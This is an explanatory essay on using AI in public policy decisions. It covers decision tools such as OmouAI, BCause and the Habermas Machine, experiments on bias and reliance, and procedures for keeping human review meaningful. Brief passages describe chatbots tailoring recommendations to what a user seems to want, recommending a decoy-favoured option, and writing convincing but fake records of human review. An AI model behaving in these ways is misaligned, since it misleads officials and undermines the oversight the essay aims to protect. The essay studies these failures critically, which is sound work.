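Laundering a political choice is more likely to succeed when the choice looks technical, like the decision by Barnett and colleagues to add up costs but average public ratings. An official could publish that formula and answer every question about it truthfully without most people realising that averaging the ratings was a political choice. Overseers with a good model of their own would be much more likely to notice, which gives some support to Caputo's view.

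If courts deferred to audits, narrow audits could make laundering worse. Suppose DOGE had tested ChatGPT on 200 grants that its own staff had already labelled, and the two had agreed on 96% of them. The system would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, but that test would have assumed that a link to DEI was a lawful reason to end a grant, which was the point in dispute. Caputo would have agencies audit for fairness as well as accuracy and document each model's purpose, so a good audit might catch this. A court would have to make sure that somebody had examined the question put to the model as well as its answers.

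Audits also need people who know the subject. Caputo notes that the federal government is cutting its expert staff just as it adopts AI. If agencies audit their models with other models, and courts use similar models to read the audits, they may all miss the same things. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, AI reviewers missed most of the slant, but so did human experts.

Caputo's most ambitious hope is that AI safety research will eventually let overseers verify an agency's reasoning in a way they can't with human officials. Such methods might show whether a model's stated reasons produced its recommendation, which would largely solve the problem of invented explanations, but they could not show whether the recommendation served the right goal. In the air-pollution case, most of the agency's scientific advisers favoured a limit of between eight and ten micrograms per cubic metre. The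 agency's head, Michael Regan, chose nine, and Congress could question him about his reasons.

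## Tools that show options, assumptions and disagreement

A minister who sees only that care-home places rank first can accept the ranking or reject it, but has little to discuss. Software could present the same analysis in a way that gives the minister much more to question, and several groups have built tools to do this. Most have checked that their tools work, but few have measured whether the tools lead to better decisions.

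### When each option wins

The simplest change is to show tipping points beside the ranking, or instead of it. In the worked ranking of the winter plan, for example, ward beds ranked first only while the weight on benefit was between 0.44 and 0.475. A minister who knows this can see how fragile the case for ward beds is and argue about how much weight benefit deserves.

Showing one tipping point at a time can miss failures that occur only when several assumptions change together. A plan for care-home places might survive either a shortage of money or a shortage of staff, but fail if both happen at once. Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impractical, since ten assumptions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations.

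Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making in the early 2000s for problems where people can't agree on the odds, or even on the right model. Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the futures in which it fails, whereas in an ordinary analysis they settle on a forecast and then look for the best option. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, use statistics to find what the bad results have in common, change the plan and try again.

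In one application, RAND tested a long-term water plan for the Inland Empire, a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The plan became very expensive mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Water managers could discuss and watch for those conditions without first agreeing on how likely they were.

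The method often compares plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best available plan would in the same future. Suppose the success of the winter plan depends on whether hospitals can hire enough nurses and whether care homes will accept most patients. The figures below are invented and show how many thousands of patients wait more than 12 hours.

| Future | Ward beds | Care-home places | Half of each |
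| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough nurses, care homes accept most patients | 15 | 20 | 18 |
| Enough nurses, care homes refuse many | 15 | 40 | 24 |
| Too few nurses, care homes accept most patients | 45 | 20 | 28 |
| Too few nurses, care homes refuse many | 45 | 40 | 41 |
| Largest regret | 25 | 25 | 9 |

The mixed plan is not the best under any of these forecasts, so a ranking based on only one of them would put another plan first. But it is never more than 9,000 long waits worse than the best plan, while each of the others could be 25,000 worse. The mixed plan would also have the best average if all four futures were equally likely, but with regrets the finance ministry and the hospitals can reach the same answer without agreeing on those odds.

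The method has its own hidden choices. Judging plans by their largest regret gives a very unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. Somebody also has to think of the futures to simulate. If nobody knows that care homes' insurance excludes patients who need oxygen, a thousand simulations will omit this restriction while making the analysis look thorough. Language models could suggest futures with little effort, or even simulate how people would react in them. But *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) warns that such simulations can be easy to read but hard to explain or defend. It adds that policy work includes training staff and coordinating departments, which a forecast doesn't do.

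### Putting the goals in the prompt

Many policy questions have no simulation available. *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025) describes a less demanding approach that RAND has tried for these questions. The researchers wrote prompts that state a policy's objectives, its resource limits, the needs of the people affected and the risks to reduce. As John Hollywood explains in RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), a language model then plays several "virtual stakeholders", who assess the current draft and suggest changes. The model keeps the changes that improve overall satisfaction, writes a new draft and repeats the process. The idea comes from operations research, where programs find good delivery routes or timetables by making one small improvement after another.

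The team used these prompts to draft a strategy for reducing violent crime. Hollywood considers the draft substantially more detailed and closer to the evidence than what the model wrote when simply asked for a strategy. He does not say who made that comparison or how. He describes the project as a very small pilot and says its drafts are suitable only for starting a discussion among people.

The main benefit is that anyone can read the list of goals. If a prompt about violent crime lists shootings and the police budget but not wrongful stops, a city councillor can notice that and add them before the model writes anything. When someone simply asks for a strategy, the model chooses the goals and nobody sees the list.

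The later steps are harder to follow. One model writes the draft, plays the critics and judges whether they are satisfied. A draft could also raise "overall satisfaction" by pleasing the police chief more than it displeases a youth worker, and the final version would read like a compromise everyone had accepted. It would be easy to save the complaints from each round, including those the model overruled, and the decision-maker would learn more from them than from the polished draft.

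### A debate with scores

*OMOUAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes OmouAI, a system in which a person debates a policy claim with simulated characters while a fixed formula computes the verdict. The objections stay on the screen. The user enters the claim, picks the characters and chooses the goals the policy should serve, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Each character has three to five values, accepts certain kinds of evidence and reasons more or less cautiously. A character may represent an affected group, argue as an expert from evidence alone, or act as a devil's advocate who only attacks.

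A language model writes the characters' arguments and sorts them into claims about the present, predictions and value judgments. It then gives each argument a score from 0 to 1. For claims about the present and predictions, the score depends on how much evidence the character finds. For value judgments, it depends on how strongly the character's values support the argument. Even without the scores, the sorting helps a minister see whether she disagrees with a forecast or with somebody's priorities.

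Users can add arguments too. The model restates the user's message as a single argument and proposes which existing argument it supports or attacks. The user confirms or corrects this and chooses one of five levels of confidence, which sets the score.

The language model takes no part in the final calculation. OmouAI offers several rules for this, including one called DF-QuAD, which Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) set out in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. It first combines all the arguments on one side:

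combined strength = 1 − (1 − s1)(1 − s2)(1 − s3)…

Each s is the strength of one argument, so extra arguments help, but by less and less. The rule then compares the combined support, p, with the combined attack, a, and adjusts the claim's starting score, b:

- If support is stronger, the final score is b + (1 − b)(p − a).
- If attack is stronger, the final score is b − b(a − p).
- If they are equal, the score stays at b.

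OmouAI gives every policy claim a neutral starting score of 0.5. Suppose the claim is that the ministry should buy care-home places. A supporting argument, that the places would free ward beds within weeks, scores 0.8. An opposing argument, that the money runs out in March, scores 0.5. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65, which is above the neutral 0.5, so the debate favours buying the places.

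A care-home manager now objects that her insurance excludes patients who need oxygen, and this objection has a score of 0.8. If it attacks the claim directly, the combined attack becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 and the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If it instead attacks the argument about freeing beds, since places that can't take these patients free fewer beds, the strength of that argument falls from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the claim falls to 0.33.

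An official replies that the ministry could provide the insurance itself. This reply has a score of 0.5. It attacks the manager's objection and halves the objection's strength to 0.4.

| Stage of the debate | Objection attacks the claim | Objection attacks the argument about freeing beds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the objection | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| After the objection | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| After the official's reply | 0.55 | 0.49 |

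With the same three people, points and scores, the result can be narrowly for or narrowly against the policy, depending on where the objection is attached, and either placement is reasonable. The result also depends on the rule. When the objection is aimed at the claim, switching to quadratic energy, another of OmouAI's rules, changes the final score from 0.55 to 0.45.

Repetition can also change the result. If two more characters had repeated the point about money in different words before the manager spoke, the claim's score would have fallen from 0.65 to 0.46. OmouAI gives the model the existing arguments and asks it for a new one or none, which should prevent obvious copies. It may not catch characters with different jobs raising the same concern in different words.

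For these reasons, the final number is not very reliable when it is close to 0.5. The diagram behind it is more useful, because it shows the official and the manager exactly where they disagree. OmouAI also gives a separate verdict for each goal, so a minister can learn that a plan helps health but worsens inequality without anyone having to weight one against the other.

Vasileiou and colleagues write that the rules guarantee that a user's change always moves the verdict in the intended direction. Freedman and colleagues proved a slightly weaker property for DF-QuAD, that a change never moves the verdict the wrong way, though it may not move it at all. For instance, if one supporting argument already has a strength of 1, a second one adds nothing. The quadratic energy rule satisfies a stricter version of this property.

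Changing a verdict does not always improve it. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a user lowered the score of a badly reasoned argument from 0.9 to 0.5, and the system's verdict changed from wrong to right. A minister could lower the score of a sound objection in the same way, but the edit would be easy to see if the department kept a record of it.

The paper on OmouAI reports no test with users, so the best evidence comes from related systems that judge questions with known answers. Freedman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged 85% of a set of medical claims correctly when asked directly. With scored arguments, it got 83% right when each claim's starting score was the model's own estimate, and about 75% when the starting score was a neutral 0.5. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used the method with a newer model to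 work out the results of real debates from six collections, including Supreme Court cases. It was right about 65% of the time, compared with 74% when the model was asked directly.

Han and colleagues' own version reached 78% accuracy. They based each argument on what a particular speaker had said, and started from another model's estimate of the answer instead of from 0.5. But that other model scored 77% by itself, so the arguments added very little.

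These results are a reason not to treat OmouAI's verdicts as forecasts. They are a weaker reason to reject its neutral starting point, because a policy claim often has no right answer to estimate, and starting from the model's opinion would bring back the hidden judgment that the system is meant to remove. A loss of accuracy might be worth accepting if people could find and correct mistakes more easily, but nobody knows yet whether they can. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), Vasileiou, Rago and two colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work without the system.

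### Links back to what people said

BCause, a discussion platform from the Open University in Britain, starts with real participants. Anastasiou and De Liddo (2025) present the platform in *BCause* as a remedy for public discussions that are scattered, shallow and disconnected from policy. De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026) explain in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* how the platform turns a meeting into recommendations.

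An organiser uploads the transcript, and a classifier marks the issues, the positions people took on them and the arguments for and against. The organiser corrects these labels and decides where each point belongs in an online debate, which other people can then join. Next, an algorithm groups similar arguments, and a language model names each group and writes a recommendation from it. A dashboard shows each recommendation with its supporting claims and links to the passages in the transcript.

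These links let an official who doubts a recommendation see within seconds what people said. They also let a participant check whether her remark was kept, which the three care-home managers could not do. Users can set the number of groups anywhere from two to eight, and a separate map shows unusual arguments even when they fit no group.

A link shows where a recommendation came from but not what it left out. If ten people at a meeting praised care-home places and two mentioned the insurance problem, a recommendation to buy more places could link accurately to the ten. An official would find the other two only by looking for opposing arguments. The language model may also word a recommendation more firmly than the remarks behind it, and a busy reader who sees a link may assume somebody has already checked the recommendation.

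De Liddo and colleagues designed the platform with civic organisations, and 35 members and partners of those organisations took part in workshops. The researchers tried it on citizens' discussions of subjects such as sustainable food, but left measuring its effects to future studies. They also describe a sister tool, DemocraticReflection, which lets an audience react by phone during a live debate. At a panel on regulating AI, with 25 people in the audience, "It will not work" reactions jumped when the speakers discussed a proposed law on liability. The tool also drafted a question about the ethics of using community data, which the moderator put to the panel. The audience was too small to prove much, but the speakers learned of its doubts while they could still respond.

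### One statement for a divided group

The best-known AI system for group deliberation, the Habermas Machine, is designed to draft statements that a group's members will endorse, which is nearly the opposite of mapping their disagreement. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published their work on the system in 2024. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in a small group write their opinions on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how much each person would endorse each draft. The group criticises the most promising statement, and the system revises it.

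*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a sample of 5,734 people in Britain, who took part in 2023. More than 56% preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Group members' views also moved closer together, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms instead of simply following the majority.

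Much of the system's appeal is that it could work at scale. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) discusses it in terms of political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma". A referendum can include everyone equally but involves little deliberation, while a carefully run citizens' panel offers equality and deliberation to only a few people. A mediator that is cheap to run might ease that trade-off.

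Critics question what the preference for its statements means. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the experiment can't distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who were given wording everyone could accept. The finance ministry and the care homes could both endorse a statement that the government should "expand care outside hospital where it is safe and affordable" and still disagree about every place the ministry wants to buy. A minister who reads it would learn what she can safely say, but very little about which plan will fail.

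The critic Volpe makes a more basic objection, that searching for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards agreement. The designers could reply that participants saw each draft and could criticise it, which is more than most people can do with an official summary of a consultation.

Pol.is, an older online tool, shows more of the disagreement. People vote on short statements written by other participants, and software groups those who vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Pol.is map of opinion with the Habermas Machine's single statement. A minister could start with the map to find out who disagrees and why, then ask for a joint statement only where agreement would be useful.

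People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* cites another study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were sceptical of the technology. If sceptics stayed away, the remaining participants would reach agreement more easily, but that agreement would be less representative of the public.

### Should the AI answer or ask questions?

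Another way to protect human judgment is to have the AI ask questions instead of making recommendations. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government, tested several designs on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. In BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), some people answered without AI and others could open a chatbot if they wished. Others received a chatbot's advice as part of the task, or used a chatbot that prompted them to reflect without giving answers. All the chatbots ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

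BIT used scenarios that reveal common biases. In the first, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a better room became available for free. More people kept the hotel room if they had already paid the full price, even though that money was gone either way. In the second, a taxi driver had either a good or a bad trip on the more reliable of two routes. After one bad trip, many people switched to the worse route. The third added a poor-value magazine subscription to a list, which can make a similar but better one look more attractive.

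| Effect | No AI | Optional AI | AI advice included | AI that prompts reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping the hotel because of money already spent | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Switching to the worse route after one bad trip | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Leaving the cheap subscription after BIT added a poor one | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points | 17 points |
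| Participants who finished | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

The first three rows show by how many percentage points the irrelevant detail moved people's choices, so smaller numbers are better. Advice that came with the task clearly reduced the first two biases. It also reduced the effect of seeing a random number before estimating how many babies are born in the United States each day. Seeing a high number rather than a low one raised the typical estimate by about 24,000 without AI and by about 2,000 with the advice.

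The same design made the third bias much worse. The chatbot often identified the poor subscription as a trick to push people towards the expensive option, then recommended the expensive option anyway. Officials use a similar trick when they pad a list with hopeless choices to make their preferred option look sensible. A minister who asks a chatbot about such a list might get a good explanation of the trick and still be advised to choose the option the officials prefer. Current models are less likely to make this mistake.

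Participants seem to have mostly followed the advice, and did well or badly according to its quality. When BIT took the chatbot away and presented similar problems about money already spent and poor-value options, those who had used it did no better than the others. The reflective version had no clear effect on the first two biases, but it made people's answers more consistent in a pair of moral dilemmas about killing one person to save five.

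Two problems limit these conclusions. BIT says in its summary that people in the third group saw advice by default, but in its description of the method it says they had to message the chatbot before they could answer. The result may therefore show what happens when people must consult an AI. Many more people also dropped out of the slower versions, and those who left differed from those who stayed. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this dropout could greatly shrink or even reverse some of the effects.

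Other researchers have directly tested whether people rely on AI advice when it is wrong, which is a separate problem from bias. In a 2021 experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that force people to think, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's answer. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them least. The systems in these studies were much weaker than today's, and more fluent explanations could make people even more likely to accept wrong answers. An explanation probably helps most when it makes an error quick to check, as a link to a transcript does.

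A more recent experiment suggests that reflection is more useful when people are about to argue with each other. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues put 1,173 Americans into groups of three to discuss policies such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Beforehand, some talked for seven minutes to a neutral chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others reflected on similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

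The chatbot groups had better discussions, with fuller reasons. About 62% of them scored above the typical group that had watched the video. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The chatbot helped only groups whose members disagreed to begin with, so it is unlikely to help advisers who already agree.

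The same language model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so participants may have learned to argue in ways that it scores highly. Li and colleagues reduced this concern by checking some of its scores against people's judgments and another model's. But the chatbot gave no advice that could be wrong, and good discussion is only an indirect sign of good decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that reflection would stop an official from accepting a bad recommendation.

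### Can simulated critics replace real ones?

If disagreement makes reflection useful, a ministry might save time by simulating it. Software can also represent the views of people who never answer consultations. *Habermolt* adds that human attention is a bottleneck even with a good AI mediator, because people must still read, write and return as a discussion develops.

But simulated critics tend to give in too easily. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents represented invented people and wrote a policy together. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Disagreement lasted only after the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget instead, where more for one priority meant less for another. By contrast, no party ever changed its position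 in Le and colleagues' simulated negotiations over semiconductor controls. Neither result looks much like a discussion among people who hold different views and sometimes persuade one another.

The simulation's settings also affect who wins. Across nearly 6,000 budget discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on other models. An official who sets up a debate between a simulated nurse and a simulated treasury economist could change the result without changing either side's arguments.

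Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 real people, who each tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety. They rated their satisfaction out of 10 at 7.6 for joining the discussion themselves, 6.9 for sending an AI agent that had interviewed them first, and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. They found sending an agent about as fair as taking part themselves. This is encouraging for people who could not otherwise attend, and basing an agent on an interview with a real person is much better than inventing the person. But the others in the discussion were all AI characters, so nobody in the study argued with another human. The ratings also measure how people felt about the process, not the quality of the budgets.

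*The Deliberative Deficit* argues that simulated deliberation is fundamentally different from real deliberation, because language models neither start with truly different perspectives nor develop them. This may be too strong as a permanent claim. Different models and better instructions could produce a wider range of arguments, and an objection can be correct even if the devil's advocate raising it doesn't believe it.

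Better models will still lack local knowledge that nobody has written down. A good model playing a care-home manager might well suggest that insurance could be a problem, but it could not know that three particular homes have policies that exclude oxygen, or whether their owners would accept a government guarantee. Real managers can also refuse to cooperate, and a minister needs to know whether they will before spending the money. The simulated manager's objection is therefore most useful as a question for an official to ask real managers.

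## Procedures that keep human review real

Whether anyone phones the real care-home managers before the ministry spends the money depends more on the office's procedures than on the software. The table lists eight steps in the order the team behind the invented winter plan would take them. Researchers have tested some of these steps in experiments, but not in a ministry choosing between policies. The case for the others rests on argument and past failures.

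| Step | In the winter plan | Support so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether AI may do the task | Software may tabulate bed numbers freely, but ranking options requires all the steps below | Argument |
| Write down goals, criteria and prompts | Officials set the weights before any scores exist | Argument, with indirect evidence |
| Form a view before seeing the ranking | Each official lists the options she expects to work | Experiments |
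| Have someone argue against the ranking | An official who prefers ward beds makes the case for them | Experiments, with a caveat |
| Record dissent | The finance ministry's objection reaches the minister in its own words | Past failures |
| Name who signs | One director answers for the note | An experiment and past failures |
| Publish the method and version | Hospitals can see the formula, the weights and the model used | Past cases |
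| Review the results | In April the ministry compares its forecasts with what happened | Argument |

### Deciding whether AI may do the task

In June 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, published guidelines for politicians, advisers and officials who use chatbots to inform decisions. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh explain that many existing rules tell people to check a chatbot's output without saying what to look for beyond wrong facts and clear bias. They imagine asking a chatbot for the best way to reduce city traffic. One answer recommends charging drivers because that is efficient, and another recommends more public transport because that serves all income levels. Both answers could pass a fact check, but they lead to different policies.

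The guidelines therefore apply whenever an output could affect any of these:

- the goal
- whose interests matter most
- the account of causes and effects
- the options and trade-offs under consideration
- the justification for a recommendation

An official who isn't sure whether these procedures apply should assume that they do. Using a chatbot to copy figures from documents into a table would normally be exempt, though somebody should still check the figures. If the official later asks the chatbot what the table means, she has to consider again whether the procedures apply.

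This test catches influence that a fact check would miss. But it covers almost everything a policy official does with a chatbot, so a busy office will be tempted to decide that the test doesn't apply to its own use. It also determines how carefully people must use a chatbot, not whether they may use one.

Ireland has a simpler rule for one task, answering questions from members of parliament. Government departments said in August 2026 that civil servants may use certain AI tools but may not use AI to generate these answers (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). The rule dates from June 2023, when the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (2023) advised against using generative AI to answer parliamentary questions or relying on it to draft government policy. The finance department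 told parliament that it followed this advice (Oireachtas, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The ban may not last. The NCSC now labels its 2023 guidance "deprecated". Its replacement, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), is advisory and includes the example of a department whose staff use an assistant for drafting help, ideas and analysis. The justice minister said that the Department of Justice did not currently use generative AI for parliamentary answers but would keep assessing new tools (Irish Examiner, *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*, 2026).

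A ban on using AI for one kind of document is easy to apply, because an official always knows whether she is writing a parliamentary answer. But a document's type is a poor guide to its influence on decisions. Irish guidelines accept AI for drafts of reports, according to The Journal's *AI can be used to create drafts of government reports*, and a report on hospital crowding could shape a minister's options far more than an answer about the number of beds in Cork. An office could sensibly ban AI for a short list of tasks and apply AlgorithmWatch's test to everything else.

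The ban also has a drawback. *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* (Burne, 2026) reports that members of the Irish parliament had asked more than 41,000 questions by early June 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025, and links the surge to AI. If that is right, people are using AI to write questions that others must answer without it.

### Before anyone sees the ranking

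An official who sees a ranking before choosing the criteria can easily, and unintentionally, choose ones that favour it. A small change in the weights reordered the winter plan. If the team writes down its weights before seeing the ranking, anyone can see whether they changed later. The team should save its prompts too, since asking for a "compelling" finding can produce one even when the data contain none. Turobov and Coyle also call for written protocols and sign-off.

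The team can't treat its first set of goals and weights as final, because analysts often discover what the problem is only as they work. A sensible rule would let them change either at any time, as long as they date the change and give a reason. Nobody has tested whether this improves policy advice. The indirect evidence comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, who found that when a prompt asked AI agents to favour a hypothesis, the agents less often stated in advance what would count as support. That suggests advance criteria make it harder to reach a slanted conclusion, but the researchers did not test whether requiring such criteria would have prevented one.

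Next, people should form their own views. Helming and Marsh illustrate this with a fictional transport official, Alex, who has to write a brief on traffic. Before opening a chatbot, Alex uses the department's files to list who has a stake in the issue, what they want and where their interests conflict, and sends the list to a manager, Morgan. Alex marks every later addition so that Morgan can ask whether it came from Alex or the chatbot. Morgan also plans to ask outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the shortlist Alex made with the chatbot's help.

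This step has better experimental support than most, because Buçinca and colleagues included it among the designs that reduced reliance on wrong AI advice. But how people form the view may matter. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, reflecting alone in writing made views slightly more extreme. Alex's list seems a good compromise, because it records what Alex knows without committing Alex to a conclusion.

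### Someone to disagree

Helming and Marsh suggest quick ways to challenge a chatbot's answer. An official can run a "swap test" by asking the same question again while claiming a different concern or audience. For the winter plan, she might write once as a finance official and once as a nurse. If the recommendation flips, the chatbot may be fitting its answer to what she seems to want. She can also show it an argument with and without the name of the organisation that made it, to see whether the name changes its assessment. If five colleagues get the same recommendation from the same model, they should treat that as one opinion.

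The swap test can show that an answer depends on what the user said about herself, but she still has to work out whether it should. A nurse and a finance official have different goals, and good advice might differ for that reason alone.

The ministry should give a person the job of arguing against the ranking, with enough time and access to the same data, even though chatbots can supply objections. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought more originally when someone truly disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. The ministry should therefore look first for an official who already prefers ward beds, or a hospital manager who expects the plan to fail. If everyone agrees, an assigned critic is probably still better than none.

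The objection then has to reach the minister intact. The Robodebt royal commission's rule for legal advice was to attach the original. Any serious dissent should likewise be attached to the recommendation in the dissenter's own words. One drawback is that officials who expect a leak or a freedom of information request may prefer to object over the phone.

AlgorithmWatch also asks for a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the team accepted or doubted, and whether the team considered other ways of framing the issue. In the New Zealand Public Service Commission's *Information request regarding public sector AI tools and data use guidance* (2026), a requester asked whether officials had used AI in particular advice to a minister, whether they had checked its references and statistics against the sources, and whether they had told the minister. With a good record, an official could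 answer these questions in minutes.

Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure has given an advanced AI assistant to 109 staff but holds no information on how individuals use AI, according to Patsy McGlone's *AQW 45093/22-27* (2026). The department says that all written material goes through review and final approval. The Executive Office, which serves the first ministers, uses AI to draft and refine briefing material and gives a similar assurance, according to Patsy McGlone's *AQW 44967/22-27* (2026). A reviewer who doesn't know which parts of a briefing came from a model can't give those parts extra attention.

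### A signature and the time to earn it

Helming and Marsh want one named owner to do the work and answer for how the chatbot influenced it, and another person to check the record. If the record shows no sign that the owner considered alternatives, the checker sends it back. Naming one owner helps because reviewers in a group may each assume that somebody else will catch a problem.

The quality of a review also depends on what the reviewer is held accountable for. In an experiment Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000, students monitoring a simulated flight showed less automation bias when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A director who signs the winter plan should therefore expect to be asked whether its claims were true, as well as whether it arrived on time.

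A reviewer's signature means little if the reviewer had no time to check the recommendation. Suppose two reviewers have 40 hours each to check 1,000 recommendations, a list about as long as the one at the US housing department. Working without breaks, they have 4.8 minutes per item if they split the list, or 2.4 minutes each if both read every item. That might be long enough to read a short rule and the model's explanation, but not to look up the law or phone anyone affected.

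Suppose two reviewers have a list of 1,000 items, and a proper check takes 20 minutes per item. Checking the whole list would take 333 hours, or just over four weeks with both working full time. If they had only one week, they could spend two minutes on each item and use the remaining 2,800 minutes to check 140 of them properly. That may be the best use of the week, but the other 860 would go through after only a glance. Officials should do this arithmetic before they commission the list, while they can still shorten it or find more reviewers.

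Time alone doesn't show whether reviewers notice errors, but an office can find out by planting some. In a second hypothetical check, a colleague secretly alters 40 of the recommendations so that they are wrong, and the reviewers catch 12 of them:

catch rate = 12 ÷ 40 = 30%

If the list also contains 50 real errors and the reviewers catch those at the same rate, they will find about 15 and miss about 35. A test with only 40 planted errors is imprecise, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, and the reviewers could miss between about 27 and 41 real errors.

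In practice nobody would know there were 50 real errors, but the test can be used to estimate the number. If the reviewers find 15 real errors and catch 30% of the planted ones, the list probably contained about 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50 real errors.

If a second pair of reviewers caught 30% of the errors the first pair missed, the two pairs together would catch 51%, and about 25 errors would pass instead of 35. The gain would be smaller if both pairs tended to overlook the same errors, as people with the same training often do.

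Airport security services routinely plant errors by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The method works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and a wrong date is much easier to notice than a missing option. The office also has to count the sound recommendations that reviewers reject, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 40 planted errors. It must correct those errors before anyone acts on the list.

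### Publishing the method

The American tariff formula showed how quickly outsiders can find a doubtful number in a published method. For AI, governments have mostly tried to publish registers of the tools they use instead.

Britain's register began in 2021, and central government bodies now have to use it. Each record describes a tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions. The register had 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

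The register still has large gaps. It covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to technology minister Ian Murray in *Government Departments: Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and somebody has to judge what counts as significant. Departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025, but the target covered only tools they had identified by March 2025 and excluded public bodies attached to the departments. Even a complete register would not record individual uses, such as an official asking a chatbot about hospital beds, or which version of the model answered. That information belongs in the published note about the decision.

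Other countries are further behind. The Irish Examiner reports that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties wants a public register, after freedom of information requests indicated that the justice department had not assessed the risks of an immigration chatbot. The minister said that appropriate risk assessment was in place. A register entry with the assessment attached would have settled the disagreement. The United States has an inventory, but Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security has failed to meet even minimal standards.

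Few members of the public will read these records. Participants in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a BritainThinks study for the British government, liked the idea of a central website but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. The study concluded that publication alone would probably have little effect on public knowledge or trust. Registers are therefore mainly useful to specialists, who need the formula, weights and test results more than a plain description of the tool.

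### Reviewing the results

AlgorithmWatch's last step is a regular meeting at which a team reviews a sample of its work and the records behind it. In the fictional transport department, the team finds that the chatbot usually starts with charges for drivers, mentions disability groups only when someone asks about them, and readily calls a policy the "consensus". The team could not have seen these patterns in a single brief. It adds a list of groups to its guidance so that officials remember to ask about them.

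That meeting improves how people use the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether the policies worked. The ministry can't easily judge the winter plan as a whole, but it can check the separate predictions. By April it will know whether hospitals hired 400 nurses, how many patients the care homes refused and how many beds each place freed. To learn from these results, it has to save the predictions in the autumn, along with the objections it rejected.

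### Delay, box-ticking and lost skill

Every step takes time, and a plan for December is much less useful in January. The small groups that settle policy overnight will skip any procedure that takes three days. Helming and Marsh want offices to schedule the checks even under pressure, but they report no trial showing that busy offices can do this. A shorter version for emergencies seems more realistic. The group could write down its goal, hear from one person who disagrees and name who is responsible, then complete the remaining steps the following week, while it can still change the plan.

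Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Australian government agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, and 112 of the 126 on the official list have done so, according to ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI*. The tracker also measures how much wording agencies share, and it rates the most formulaic statement as "0% bespoke". Shared wording can be sensible, but readers learn little about an agency from a statement that would suit any other. AI makes the problem worse, because an official can ask a chatbot to write a convincing record of how she challenged its output. Faking a review is much harder when officials are tested with planted errors and questioned face to face.

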